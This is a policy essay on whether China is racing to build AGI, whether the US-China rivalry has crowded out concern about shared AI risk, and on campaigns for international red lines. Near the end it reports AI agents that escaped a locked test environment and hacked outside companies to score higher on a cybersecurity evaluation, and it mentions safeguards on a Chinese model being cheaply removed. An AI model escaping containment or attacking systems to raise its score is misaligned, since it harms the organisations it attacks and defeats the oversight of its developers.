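China's State Council issued guidelines for the "AI+" Initiative in August 2025 to spread AI through industry, science, public services and government. Beijing wants AI in 90 percent of the economy by 2030, but *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy* (Singer, 2025) predicts that it will miss this goal. The guidelines do not mention AGI. According to Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*, the Chinese professor Gong Ke pointed this out to a panel in Davos and added that they do not mention chips either. He had a reason to reassure a foreign audience, and his remark about chips weakens his evidence. China has an enormous chip programme, so a subject's absence from the guidelines doesn't show that the state has no interest in it.

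The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature passed in March 2026, includes commitments to encourage several kinds of AI, including agents and robots, and to "explore development paths" for AGI. *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a forum discussion, points out that the AGI commitment takes up less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. It may not even refer to AGI, because the Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) nevertheless calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. Because these plans usually affect which provincial leaders win promotion, as a participant in the forum discussion noted, even a brief mention can direct a lot of money.

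The annual government work report, published at the same time, left out AGI. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of short comments, the writer Johanna Costigan infers that Beijing considers AGI worth researching but not urgent. Commentators disagree about how much the plan emphasizes AI overall. Caixin Global's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued". Martin Chorzempa, an economist who contributed to the DigiChina collection, counted 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the 2021 plan. His count makes "subdued" hard to accept for AI as a whole, though the word fits the plan's treatment of AGI.

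Computing power is a better test of China's aims than wording, because training a leading model takes huge numbers of chips working together. Transformer argues that a serious, American-style state effort to build AGI would require centralized computing power, and it finds no concerted move towards this. Chinese planners do want a national network that pools computing power, but its purpose is to send work to idle data centres. Kendra Schaefer, an analyst at Trivium China, explains in the DigiChina collection that China's cloud systems use only about 28 percent of their capacity, against roughly 60 percent in the United States. The planners also want to explore "ultra-large" clusters, which could train a leading model. If the state built one and reserved it for a single laboratory, that would be strong evidence that its aim had changed.

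### The crash programme China does have

Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told Congress in April 2026 that China was pursuing a "Manhattan Project-like program" for chips. The government supports companies that make chipmaking tools, while Huawei coordinates a network of factories. These companies want to raise output of advanced chips from 20,000 wafers a year to 100,000 within one or two years. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the most advanced kind of chip-printing machine, which American-led controls keep China from buying, though Chan thinks practical use is probably years away.

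Outsiders found out about this effort, including the prototype. An AGI programme of similar size would be at least as hard to hide. China could still be hiding a small programme, but its spending would not match that of American companies.

Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, also by Chan, reports that after Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200, Beijing limited imports of the chip to favour Chinese chipmakers. Leaders who expected AGI within two or three years would probably have bought every H200 they could get. China's leaders instead accepted slower AI progress for the sake of independence later, which suggests that they expect a long competition.

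Chan describes Chinese developers as competing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines. The robot maker Unitree, for example, built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Some of this emphasis comes from necessity, because companies short of chips have to make their models more efficient. Their focus on efficiency therefore doesn't show what they would do with more chips.

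Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told Transformer that the Communist Party has long taken a "very instrumental" view of AI, asking what it can do for the Party's economic, political and social goals five years ahead. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, Sheehan (2024) nonetheless found that safety had risen on Beijing's list of priorities, though it remained tied to geopolitical competition.

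### The strongest case that the state is racing

Johnson (2025) argues the opposite in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, a paper for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington institute that mainly studies America's rivals. He thinks it is a mistake to ask whether Beijing wants AGI or widespread use of AI, because officials think the two help each other. Wide use earns money and political support, and advanced research makes China self-reliant.

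His best evidence comes from local initiatives. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence opened in 2020, with support from the city and the science ministry, to work on agents with human cognitive abilities. In 2023 Beijing's city government adopted measures to promote AGI, including pooling computing power from several cloud providers and paying for research on large models. Anhui province had a three-year plan, and Shanghai announced an AGI programme in April 2025. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes similar initiatives in Wuhan, where researchers hope that exposing AI to real-world problems will make it more general.

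Johnson is less convincing on the national government. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the party's leadership body, to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. Xi did not mention AGI in the passages Johnson quotes, but Johnson calls the speech a "tacit endorsement" of it. He similarly concludes that the AI+ guidelines "effectively" made applied AGI a national goal, although the term does not appear in them. He also treats official references to general-purpose large models as references to AGI. If "AGI" means any model that can do many different jobs, China is certainly pursuing it, but so is every other country that trains chatbots.

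The local programmes weaken one argument that China is not racing to AGI, which is that it has no single giant cluster of chips. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing institute, doubts that ever larger language models will lead to AGI and thinks a general intelligence must be able to act in the physical world. A state that agreed with him could pursue AGI through robots without such a cluster. The lack of one is therefore good evidence against an American-style race, but weaker evidence against a slower Chinese attempt.

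ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presents a debate between someone who believes China is racing to AGI and a sceptic. ChinaTalk judged the sceptic's case stronger, especially about the government, because it found no clear evidence that senior policymakers expect AGI soon. The believer's best point was that official attention had grown since DeepSeek's success in early 2025, although much of the enthusiasm went into adding DeepSeek's models to existing products, including air conditioners.

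### What Chinese companies want

The claim about companies is much better supported. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, says publicly that he wants to create AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said in September 2025 that AGI was a certainty and that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* quotes Zhang Peng, head of Zhipu (also called Z.ai), on how he expects to reach AGI. Engineers would first build a "brain" that understands language, images and the physical world, then give it hands and feet and feed the results of its actions back to it so that it keeps learning.

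These statements are sincere enough to guide research, but Chinese companies, like American ones, also have reason to talk about AGI because it attracts investors and talented staff. The Chinese companies have far smaller budgets. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. When Chan testified, the four largest American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total. American spending therefore sets the pace, and the Chinese laboratories are trying to stay close behind.

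The Chinese state could still enlist these companies in a national effort, since it controls their licences and influences their funding and supply of chips. So far it has mostly pushed them towards products and Chinese hardware. In the DigiChina collection, Charles Sun of Yale describes how subsidies and public contracts lead companies to adopt official priorities before anyone orders them to. Zhipu, for example, adapted its models to Huawei's chips before the Five-Year Plan was final.

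### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, cited the finding when urging Congress to act against China. The British AI Security Institute estimated a gap of four to seven months, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the institute compared the best open-weight models, which happened to be Chinese, with the best closed ones.

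A lag of a few months is evidence of a country's ability but little evidence of its aims. A country that only wanted to follow the leader closely and sell cheaper versions would show the same steady gap as one trying hard but failing to overtake it.

Focusing on how far Chinese systems lag can also distract people from the danger they pose. CNAS (2026), a report from a Washington national security think tank, recommends judging the systems by what they can do instead, and concludes that they can already contribute meaningfully to cyberattacks.

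### Copied models and the army

In *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), the House Select Committee on China announced the results of a seven-month investigation with the House Homeland Security Committee. Both chairmen are Republicans who argue for tighter restrictions on China. In their joint report, published on 20 November 2026, they say that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models, then trained their own models on those answers, a technique called distillation.

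Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all reported such campaigns. Their accounts of attempts on their own systems are reliable, but the companies also have a commercial interest. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* reports that they fear cheaper imitations will take their customers. Chan thinks that the companies should stop the copying but that it explains only part of China's progress, because Chinese laboratories publish real innovations that American researchers recognize.

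Heavy copying by Chinese laboratories would count against the idea that China is about to win, because a laboratory that learns from another's finished models stays behind it.

The chairmen dispute that Chinese models are safely six months behind. Their main example is a Zhipu model that, according to an American AI company, could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release only five months earlier. Five months is hardly different from six, so the example is weak evidence that the gap has closed, but it does show that dangerous abilities now reach the public quickly. The House Homeland Security Committee adds that users can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

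The report's account of what Beijing wants contains less about AGI than its tone might suggest. In the foreword, the chairmen describe *America* as the country "racing to build 'Super Intelligence'", while Beijing uses "stolen intelligence to close the gap" and seeks market share and lasting dependence. They cite a State Council instruction to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". They also have evidence that the strategy is working. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026), a review of the report, notes that in August open-weight models received 60 percent of American requests through OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models. Most of those models were Chinese. Uren found the section on security risks "a bit handwavy", since hidden flaws could exist in any country's models.

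China's military use of AI doesn't settle the question either. The US–China commission described the Chinese army's search for Nvidia chips. That search fits the Five-Year Plan, which, according to the defence publisher Janes, gives priority to "intelligentised" warfare that relies on AI and autonomous systems. An army would want good chips for drones, targeting and cyberattacks whether or not its government believed in AGI.

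### How a false belief could become true

If American officials wrongly believe that China is racing to AGI, their response could lead China to start racing. They might speed up their own work, restrict China's access to chips and announce that they intend to dominate. Chinese officials cannot see the belief behind these actions, which look the same as those of a country seeking to dominate for its own sake. If China responds with a crash programme, American officials will take it as proof that they were right. Rendall and colleagues warn that China "may feel compelled" to race in this way.

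The process also requires Beijing to believe that AGI is both possible soon and decisive. AEI's *China's AI Strategy* (2025) reports that at a Washington event in 2025, an audience member asked why Xi Jinping had not reacted more strongly to what American laboratories were saying. If he believed them, he should have found even a small American lead almost intolerable. The article answers that Chinese policymakers care far more about putting AI to use in the near term. Their doubts about AGI have slowed the process, and a striking American breakthrough could remove those doubts faster than any speech.

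The race narrative can also make it harder for people in China to argue for caution. Samm Sacks of New America was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant told her group that the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made it very hard for Chinese advocates of safety guardrails to make their case. This is one person's account, but opponents of safety rules in Washington similarly cited China.

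If Beijing does begin a crash programme to build AGI, both sides will say they predicted it. Americans who warned of a race will say that the race was under way all along, and Ó hÉigeartaigh will say that they caused it. Dated evidence of what China was doing in 2025 and 2026 will be the best way to judge between these explanations.

### Did American statements change Chinese policy?

American actions clearly changed Chinese policy on chips. Chan traces the acceleration to the first Trump administration's restrictions on Huawei and chipmaking machines and to the Biden administration's controls of 2022 and 2023. Nvidia had at least 90 percent of China's AI chip market before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese companies had 41 percent. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* says China still has an incentive to push harder for self-reliance. The Five-Year Plan's drafters promised "extraordinary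 measures" for key technologies. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) quotes a researcher who recalls that, five years earlier, Chinese science policymakers still worried mainly about catching up.

It is much harder to show that American talk about AGI changed anything in China. The Chinese government became more protective of its AI industry in early 2025. Bank of China announced one trillion yuan of investment, and the government told leading AI figures to avoid travelling to the United States. But DeepSeek had just shown that the industry was worth protecting, which is enough to explain these steps. The reference to AGI in the 2026 plan also has a domestic source. Beijing's city government wrote of "exploring new paths" to AGI in May 2023, a year and a half before the American commission called for a race, and the national planners used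 almost the same phrase.

Days after the American plan of July 2025, Premier Li Qiang responded with a plan for global AI governance and a call for solidarity. A year later, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), China launched an international AI organization with 29 founding members, none of them a major Western democracy. Xi presented open-source AI as a public good. China is competing for influence over standards and for the loyalty of poorer countries, and this depends on other countries using Chinese models.

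Reports that Beijing is considering export restrictions on its most advanced models support the opposite view. Chinese laboratory leaders, however, told Asia Society researchers that they felt no government pressure to stop publishing models. If Beijing does impose restrictions, it will be treating its best models much as Washington treats advanced chips, and it will lose some of the influence it gains by giving them away.

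## Has the shared threat been crowded out?

Critics say the race narrative misjudges China and also leaves less room for other approaches to AI. Kwan Yee Ng, who works on international AI governance at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that the race framing "crowds out room for more meaningful policy and engagement". She could mean that the shared threat gets less attention, that fewer policies address it, or that people use the language of shared threat less often. The evidence differs for each, and much of it comes from research on other questions.

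### Counting mentions

Nobody appears to have published a yearly count, from 2023 to 2026, of warnings about extinction or loss of control and warnings about China in the same hearings, bills or newspapers. That would be the obvious way to compare the attention each received. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a paper on how people make sense of AI, describes the large-scale study of AI discourse as still "relatively small". It cites one analysis that sorts AI news into four narratives: existential risk, effective accelerationism (the view that developers should build powerful AI as fast as they can), immediate risks to society, and a balance of risks. Rivalry with China has no category of its own, so the analysis could not show that it had replaced existential risk, even if it found existential risk losing ground.

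The best figures on press coverage come from *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*. It labels words by the kind of situation they evoke, so "risk" and "harm" can fall under the same label. Labels related to danger rose from 1.76 percent of the total before ChatGPT's release to 2.19 percent afterwards, an increase of about a quarter. But the danger group also covers deception, weapons and crime, so a story about AI-written scams counts as much as one about extinction. The paper came out in August 2024, so it can show alarm rising but not what happened to it later.

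Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells offer the most detailed counts for official texts. They applied 30 thematic codes to their 25 American texts and recorded how often each appeared. "Security" was the most frequent, with 1,367 uses, followed by "risk" with 1,135. "Militarization" had 575 and "adversary" 255. Longer documents add more to these totals, and the extinction statement is a single sentence, so the totals are weak evidence of which framing was dominant.

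Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's comparisons between documents are more useful. Militarization made up 1.6 percent of the codes in Biden's 2023 order and 10.7 percent in a report by the National Security Commission on AI, which they date to 2019 and which mentions China 696 times. It made up 43.7 percent in a 2020 Congressional Research Service report. Most of the threat-centered government texts came from Trump's first term and most of the risk-centered ones from Biden's, but they call this pattern inconclusive because some of Trump's early orders also read like risk management. If the pattern is real, rivalry was already in official documents when scientists began warning governments about extinction, so it could hardly have pushed out a shared-threat view that had never dominated those documents. They submitted the article in November 2024, so it cannot show how Trump's return changed the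 balance.

#### What members of Congress talk about

The closest thing to a survey of Congress is an undated forum post, *What Washington Says About AGI*. The post used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to search for every member's public statements on AI and GPT-4o to score them. The search found nothing substantial for 151 members. Most of the others mentioned competition with China when they talked about AI, and the most conservative were more likely to discuss nothing else about AI.

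Only about 20 members seemed to take AGI seriously. The post names 21, and by its descriptions, seven of them (six Republicans and a Democrat) cared only or mainly about losing a race to China. The other 14, including four Republicans, showed at least some concern about safety. So members focused on the race are a minority of the few who talk about AGI. Small differences in the results mean little, because the author calls the scores noisy, used an AI to write much of the code, and collected the data only once.

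One of the quotations shows the kind of substitution critics have in mind. Representative Bruce Westerman, an Arkansas Republican, said that humankind might have been better off without discovering AI, but he treated the race as a reason not to act on that fear, saying that "the cat's out of the bag" and that it was "definitely a race".

Accounts of Congress suggest that appeals to an AI race became more common between 2023 and early 2026, but they differ too much to measure the change. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) covers six Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. The hearings' titles concern regulation, journalism, election deepfakes and company insiders, and none mentions China. Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026) describes House members citing the race to support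 environmental waivers for mineral refineries, more coal production and investment in energy for data centres, while Democrats used it to attack Trump's export policy. However, the Senate hearings came from a subcommittee on privacy and law, and Roll Call was looking for examples of the race argument.

Other subjects besides China also compete with the shared threat for limited time at hearings. At a House hearing that Newsday reported, members worried about federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, sexual deepfakes, military systems that refuse to kill on moral grounds, and AI's use of energy. Beall (2025), a witness before a House committee that June, said the United States was in one race with China for commercial dominance and in another of "humanity against time and our own creation". He said the second race got less attention because it was harder to grasp. If he is right,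 it would be hard to draw attention to the shared threat even without a rival.

Attention to the shared threat has since recovered somewhat. LaCasse (2026) reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that, after several prominent cyber incidents, lawmakers of both parties were floating proposals by September 2026 because they feared developers might lose control of advanced models. Trump and Xi met in Washington about two weeks later.

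### What voters choose when China is in the question

If the argument about China drives out concern for safety, it should do so among voters, who hear it constantly. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports the most cited survey, which Gallup ran in 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Eric Schmidt set up to strengthen American competitiveness. The think tank's mission makes a bias towards caution unlikely. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes a poll by Change Research that directly asked voters to weigh stricter rules against a Chinese lead. The other surveys in the table come from Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) and a conservative polling project, America's New Majority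 Project (2024).

| Survey | Sample | What it asked | Names China? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | US adults, nationally representative | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as quickly as possible even with fewer rules? | No | Rules 80%, speed 9%, unsure 11% |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters, online panels, June 2026 | Mandatory safety and security standards, or no regulation, with users responsible for illegal acts? | No | Standards 78%, no regulation 8% |
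| Swartz | 2,702 registered voters, April 2026 | Stricter rules, even if China might take the lead? | Yes | A majority for stricter rules |
| America's New Majority Project | US voters, June 2024 | Which is the greater risk to Americans' safety: rapid AI development in the US, or China becoming the world leader in AI? | Yes | China 43%, rapid development 36% |
| Pew Research Center | 3,488 adults, June 2026 | How important is it that the US lead the world in developing AI? | No | Extremely or very 43%, somewhat 34%, not too or not at all 22% |

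Voters preferred rules to speed whether or not the question mentioned China. When asked which danger was greater, they were more worried about China, but people can hold that view and still want safety rules at home. In the Gallup survey, 79 percent also said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. If everyone answered both questions, at least 59 percent of Americans wanted the United States to lead in AI and were willing to slow its development for safety.

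Differences by age support the same conclusion. Pew found that 56 percent of people aged 65 or over thought American leadership extremely or very important, compared with 26 percent of those under 30. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 73 percent of the oldest voters were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41 percent of the youngest. Older Americans therefore care most about leadership and worry most about the technology. These averages could combine some people who care about leadership with others who worry about AI, but they don't suggest that one concern displaces the other.

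None of these surveys shows how naming China affects people's answers. Testing that would require asking a random half of the sample a question that mentions China and the other half the same question without it. In March 2025, Change Research asked 2,299 voters about rules that might make American companies less competitive globally, and a majority favoured the rules then too, but that was a different sample, a year earlier, with different wording. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* comes closer by asking the question both ways. On a ten-point scale, 37 percent gave the highest score for the importance of American leadership and 38 percent gave the highest score for concern about Chinese leadership, so naming China made almost no difference.

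America's New Majority Project did find an effect when it asked about restrictions on AI before and after raising the threat of Chinese leadership. It concluded that the threat could "soften support for restrictions", though rapid development remained a minority position. The design exaggerates the effect if respondents guess from the repeated question that they ought to reconsider.

#### An early experiment

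Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, did use random assignment. As Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* explains, everyone first read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the two countries was beginning. Some participants then read one of three short news articles:

- a national security official's case for investing heavily to stay ahead of China
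- a warning, quoting Elon Musk, that an arms race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war
- the same warning with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Participants then said how much they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind, and that it should work hard to cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some advantages. Neither the nationalist article nor the appeal to common humanity changed either answer much. Only the Musk article had a clear effect, reducing support for military investment by 27 percent. Since it made the same claim about war as the Hawking article, its greater effect may be due to who was speaking or to the added appeal to humanity.

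The two answers were almost unrelated (correlation −0.05), so people who wanted more military AI were about as likely as anyone else to want cooperation. Zhang and Dafoe noted that many participants did not see the policies as alternatives. This is evidence that people do not simply trade one framing off against the other. But the experiment concerned surveillance and weapons, took place years before ChatGPT, and used a single short article, which is a weak influence compared with years of political speeches.

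Concern about loss of control is broad when pollsters ask about it. The AI Policy Institute found that 84 percent of voters, including 82 percent of Republicans, agreed that the risk was serious and that Congress should address it. The poll asked voters to agree or disagree with statements and gave no opposing case, which tends to inflate agreement. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) avoids that problem by asking people in seven countries to choose between sets of regulations with randomly varied features. On average they preferred safety to innovation and international rules to national ones. Those preferences might change if international rules meant giving up a lead.

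### Policy that did not happen

The best evidence that the rivalry has blocked safety policy would be a safety measure that officials stopped while citing China. Trump nearly did this in 2026. According to an article posted by Senator Banks's office (2026), Trump postponed signing an executive order on AI because it might hurt American competitiveness. He told reporters that he didn't want "to do anything that's going to get in the way of that lead". Less than two weeks later he signed a similar order, which asked companies to voluntarily share advanced models before release.

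The argument about China delayed a safety measure but did not stop it. It may also have weakened the order, since voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey preferred required review to voluntary review by 65 percent to 22 percent. But the administration had long preferred voluntary arrangements, and its allies in industry wanted them too. The other cases are no clearer. Governor Newsom gave reasons unrelated to China when he vetoed California's testing bill, and the Senate rejected the ban on state AI laws despite warnings about China.

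Abiri also argues that the logic of the race reduces international coordination to "toothless declarations of principle". But the Bletchley Declaration was already toothless in 2023, so although racing may explain why governments never went further, it can't explain why they started with a weak declaration.

The same politician can also support both rivalry with China and AI safety legislation. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the congressman who mocked the sale of advanced chips to China, said he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to align with human values and obey the laws that apply to people.

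### What "safety" sits next to

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, tried to measure the meaning of words in official policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China from 2023 to 2025. They moved a 15-word window along each text and calculated, for every pair of words, how much more often the two appeared in the same window than chance would predict. On their scale, 0 means chance and 1 means that the words never appear apart. The words that score highest with "safety" give a rough idea of what each government means by it.

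In the European texts the closest term was "health" (0.52), as in rules for medical devices. In the American texts it was "robustness" (0.38), followed by "reliability". In the Chinese texts *anquan*, which covers both safety and security, was closest to "stability" (0.24). Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same words to regulate different things, so agreeing to the same principles would not align their rules.

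The 20 words nearest to "safety" in the American texts include "harm", "auditor" and "employment", but none for China, an adversary or control. These texts did not associate safety with a rival or with losing control of AI, which is some evidence against a general change in the word's meaning, at least in regulatory documents. But the American example that Guo and Zhang mention is Biden's 2023 order, and combining three years of texts would hide any difference between his administration's language and Trump's.

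The measurements are also fragile. In the American texts, "robustness" appears in only 15 windows, 14 of which also contain "safety". A single use of a word produces 15 windows if the window moves one word at a time, so the strongest American association probably depends on one sentence. The finding for "harm" is firmer because the word appears in 657 windows, although its score is only 0.18. Guo and Zhang acknowledge that policy texts may not match practice and that their study is a snapshot. Their claim that the results undermine explanations based on rivalry is less cautious, because two governments can race each other while regulating different things.

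*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), by contrast, codes 44 American and Chinese documents for agreement about AI risks and how to govern them. Because it aims to find subjects for talks, it reports only areas of strong or moderate overlap. It can suggest where the two governments might start, but it can't show how much of their agreement is only verbal.

### Separating rivalry from other causes

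Even if a perfect count showed warnings about extinction falling as talk of China rose, rivalry would be only one possible cause. The government changed in January 2025, and Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, as new presidents often do with their predecessors' orders. Companies were already lobbying for fewer rules and would have found another argument without China. Some of Trump's advisers also doubted that AGI was near, which gave them less reason to fear losing control of it, whatever they thought of China.

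Comparisons can help separate these causes. British ministers removed "safety" from their institute's name in 2025 without mentioning China in the announcement, so governments can change course on safety without giving rivalry as the reason. In September 2026, loss of control returned to Congress's agenda after AI systems had attacked real organizations, while members of both parties were still talking about the race. If rivalry had been suppressing the subject, it should have returned when relations improved. The timing suggests that much of the earlier silence reflected the lack of a vivid event.

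The evidence shows that China dominates what Congress says about AI, but not that the shared threat lost attention, since few members had ever discussed it. Some people do talk about China instead of the shared threat, as Westerman did and as Kuiken did in answering Axios about losing control of AGI, but nobody has measured how common this is.

The case is weaker on policy. Trump's postponed order shows that the China argument can delay a safety measure, and lobbyists clearly believe it can do more. But attributing the general lack of binding rules to rivalry requires evidence that Congress would otherwise have passed them. The surveys can't provide that evidence, because public support for a policy often fails to become law.

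The strongest evidence that the shared threat has been crowded out is the change in vocabulary, though only in part of the American government. The main example is the renamed American institute. Officials rewrote its purpose when they did because the government had changed, but much of the new purpose came from rivalry with China.

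## Who has tried to restore a humanity-wide framing, and how far have they got?

From 2024 onwards, scientists, campaigners, a senator and eventually the heads of the leading American laboratories tried to persuade governments that advanced AI endangers everyone, whoever builds it. Until the summer of 2026, they gathered many signatures but had little effect on American policy. In July, some of OpenAI's AI agents broke into other companies' systems, and before the end of September President Trump had chief executives sign a promise at the White House to keep such AI under control. The promise was voluntary, and the best-known appeal of those months also included a request that Washington keep advanced chips from China.

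### Scientists from both countries

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Western and Chinese scientists, began in England in October 2023. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for research behind modern AI, have signed its statements. So has Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, who won the same prize.

In Beijing in March 2024 the participants proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross: copying or improving itself without human approval, seeking power, helping people build weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceiving its makers. In Venice that September they asked governments to prepare for AI emergencies and to support research on verification, so that countries could check each other's claims. In Shanghai in July 2025 they wanted developers to give assurances of safety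 before deploying their most advanced systems.

Scientists calling for red lines on AI answer "what about China?" by pointing out that Chinese scientists help write their statements. This is good evidence that fear of losing control of AI isn't confined to the West, but weaker evidence of what the Chinese state would accept, although some of the participants advise it. Neither government made the red lines binding. The closest official step came in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) cites this as a precedent because the agreement addressed a shared danger without trying to settle the rivalry. However, both governments had military reasons to want the agreement, so the scientists deserve little credit for it.

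### Two petitions in autumn 2025

On 22 September 2025 Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel peace laureate, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations. More than 200 public figures and over 70 organizations signed it, including Hinton, Bengio and employees of several leading laboratories. They wanted governments to agree on international red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The call was easier to sign because it left the choice of lines to governments, but that also made it harder to act on.

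The signers dealt with China by asking for rules that would apply to every developer. This fully addresses the problem only if someone can enforce the rules, and the United States refused to discuss the idea. Two days later, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that his government rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI.

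Beijing was also making a global appeal. At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders soon afterwards, Xi promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation that would set governance rules and treat AI as a "public good for the international community", according to Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. Americans who asked for international rules now sounded a little like Chinese diplomats, even when they wanted something quite different. Xi was offering poorer countries access and a say in standards, whereas the petitioners wanted to ban certain systems.

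The Statement on Superintelligence, organized by the Future of Life Institute, which Max Tegmark heads, followed on 22 October 2025. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely and strong public support for building it. The signers included Hinton, Bengio and Prince Harry, as well as Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist; Susan Rice, Obama's former national security adviser; and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. More than 100,000 people eventually signed.

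The statement is a single sentence that doesn't mention China. Tegmark had addressed the rivalry a year earlier in his reply to Amodei's entente proposal, arguing that neither country can win a race to build something neither can control. That argument persuades people who already think control is unlikely. It carried little weight with officials who doubted that AGI was near, or who trusted American engineers to manage it, and no great power took up the prohibition.

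### The Sanders panel

Bernie Sanders brought the argument to Congress in spring 2026 by inviting two Chinese scientists to a Capitol Hill panel on the existential threat from AI, where an American audience could hear that people in China shared the worry. The industry-funded American Edge Project replied that he had walked into a propaganda campaign. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the related argument that year that the real threat to AI safety was letting other nations set the standards.

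Critics say that such appeals serve Beijing, and China would gain if the United States alone held back. But that does not mean the scientists are wrong about the danger, or that they want only one side to stop. Bessent's argument is also a weaker reply than it sounds, because an American safety standard would still need to specify what developers must do to keep control of their systems, and his administration had spent its first year removing such requirements.

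By September, Sanders was drafting a bill to ban superintelligence, with 20-year prison sentences for people who worked on it, according to Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*. The US could not enforce the bill in China, so it would need a matching Chinese commitment to answer the objection his panel had tried to address.

### The July incident

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two companies, Modal Labs and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, said it was the first breach he had felt "viscerally", and that the industry might have to pace development so that society had time to prepare, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows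 for safety slowdown* (2026) reports.

Until then, people who warned about loss of control had relied mostly on laboratory tests and reasoning about future systems. Now they could point to an event in which agents had pursued a goal by means nobody had authorized. An American company's system had attacked other companies with no foreign government involved, and a larger American lead over China would not have prevented it.

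Outsiders disagree about how much this one event changed. The writer Jasmine Sun recalled on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that in mid-August the public knew about the hack but was much angrier about data centres. In her account, that anger later merged with fear of misaligned agents. Sanders had helped by persuading people on the left that AI risk was more than the companies' marketing. Many of them had distrusted safety advocates, whom they saw as part of the same Silicon Valley circle as the companies.

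Public alarm peaked in September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that the laboratories were racing to build something that could destroy humanity. Noahpinion admits not knowing why his resignation caught on when several earlier ones had not. A 2024 survey had already found that the median AI researcher put the chance of a catastrophe as bad as extinction at 5 to 10 percent. The July hack may have been one reason for the public's alarm, but an AI system had also just solved a famous open problem in mathematics, and people could see how much better the models had become. Altman and Amodei both gave the hack as a reason for wanting to slow down, so it was clearly a turning point for the heads of the laboratories.

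### "Pacing the Frontier"

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The Next Web reported that 1,134 people had signed it at launch, asking Washington for a way to slow AI. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, later reported 1,324 signers. They included Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence.

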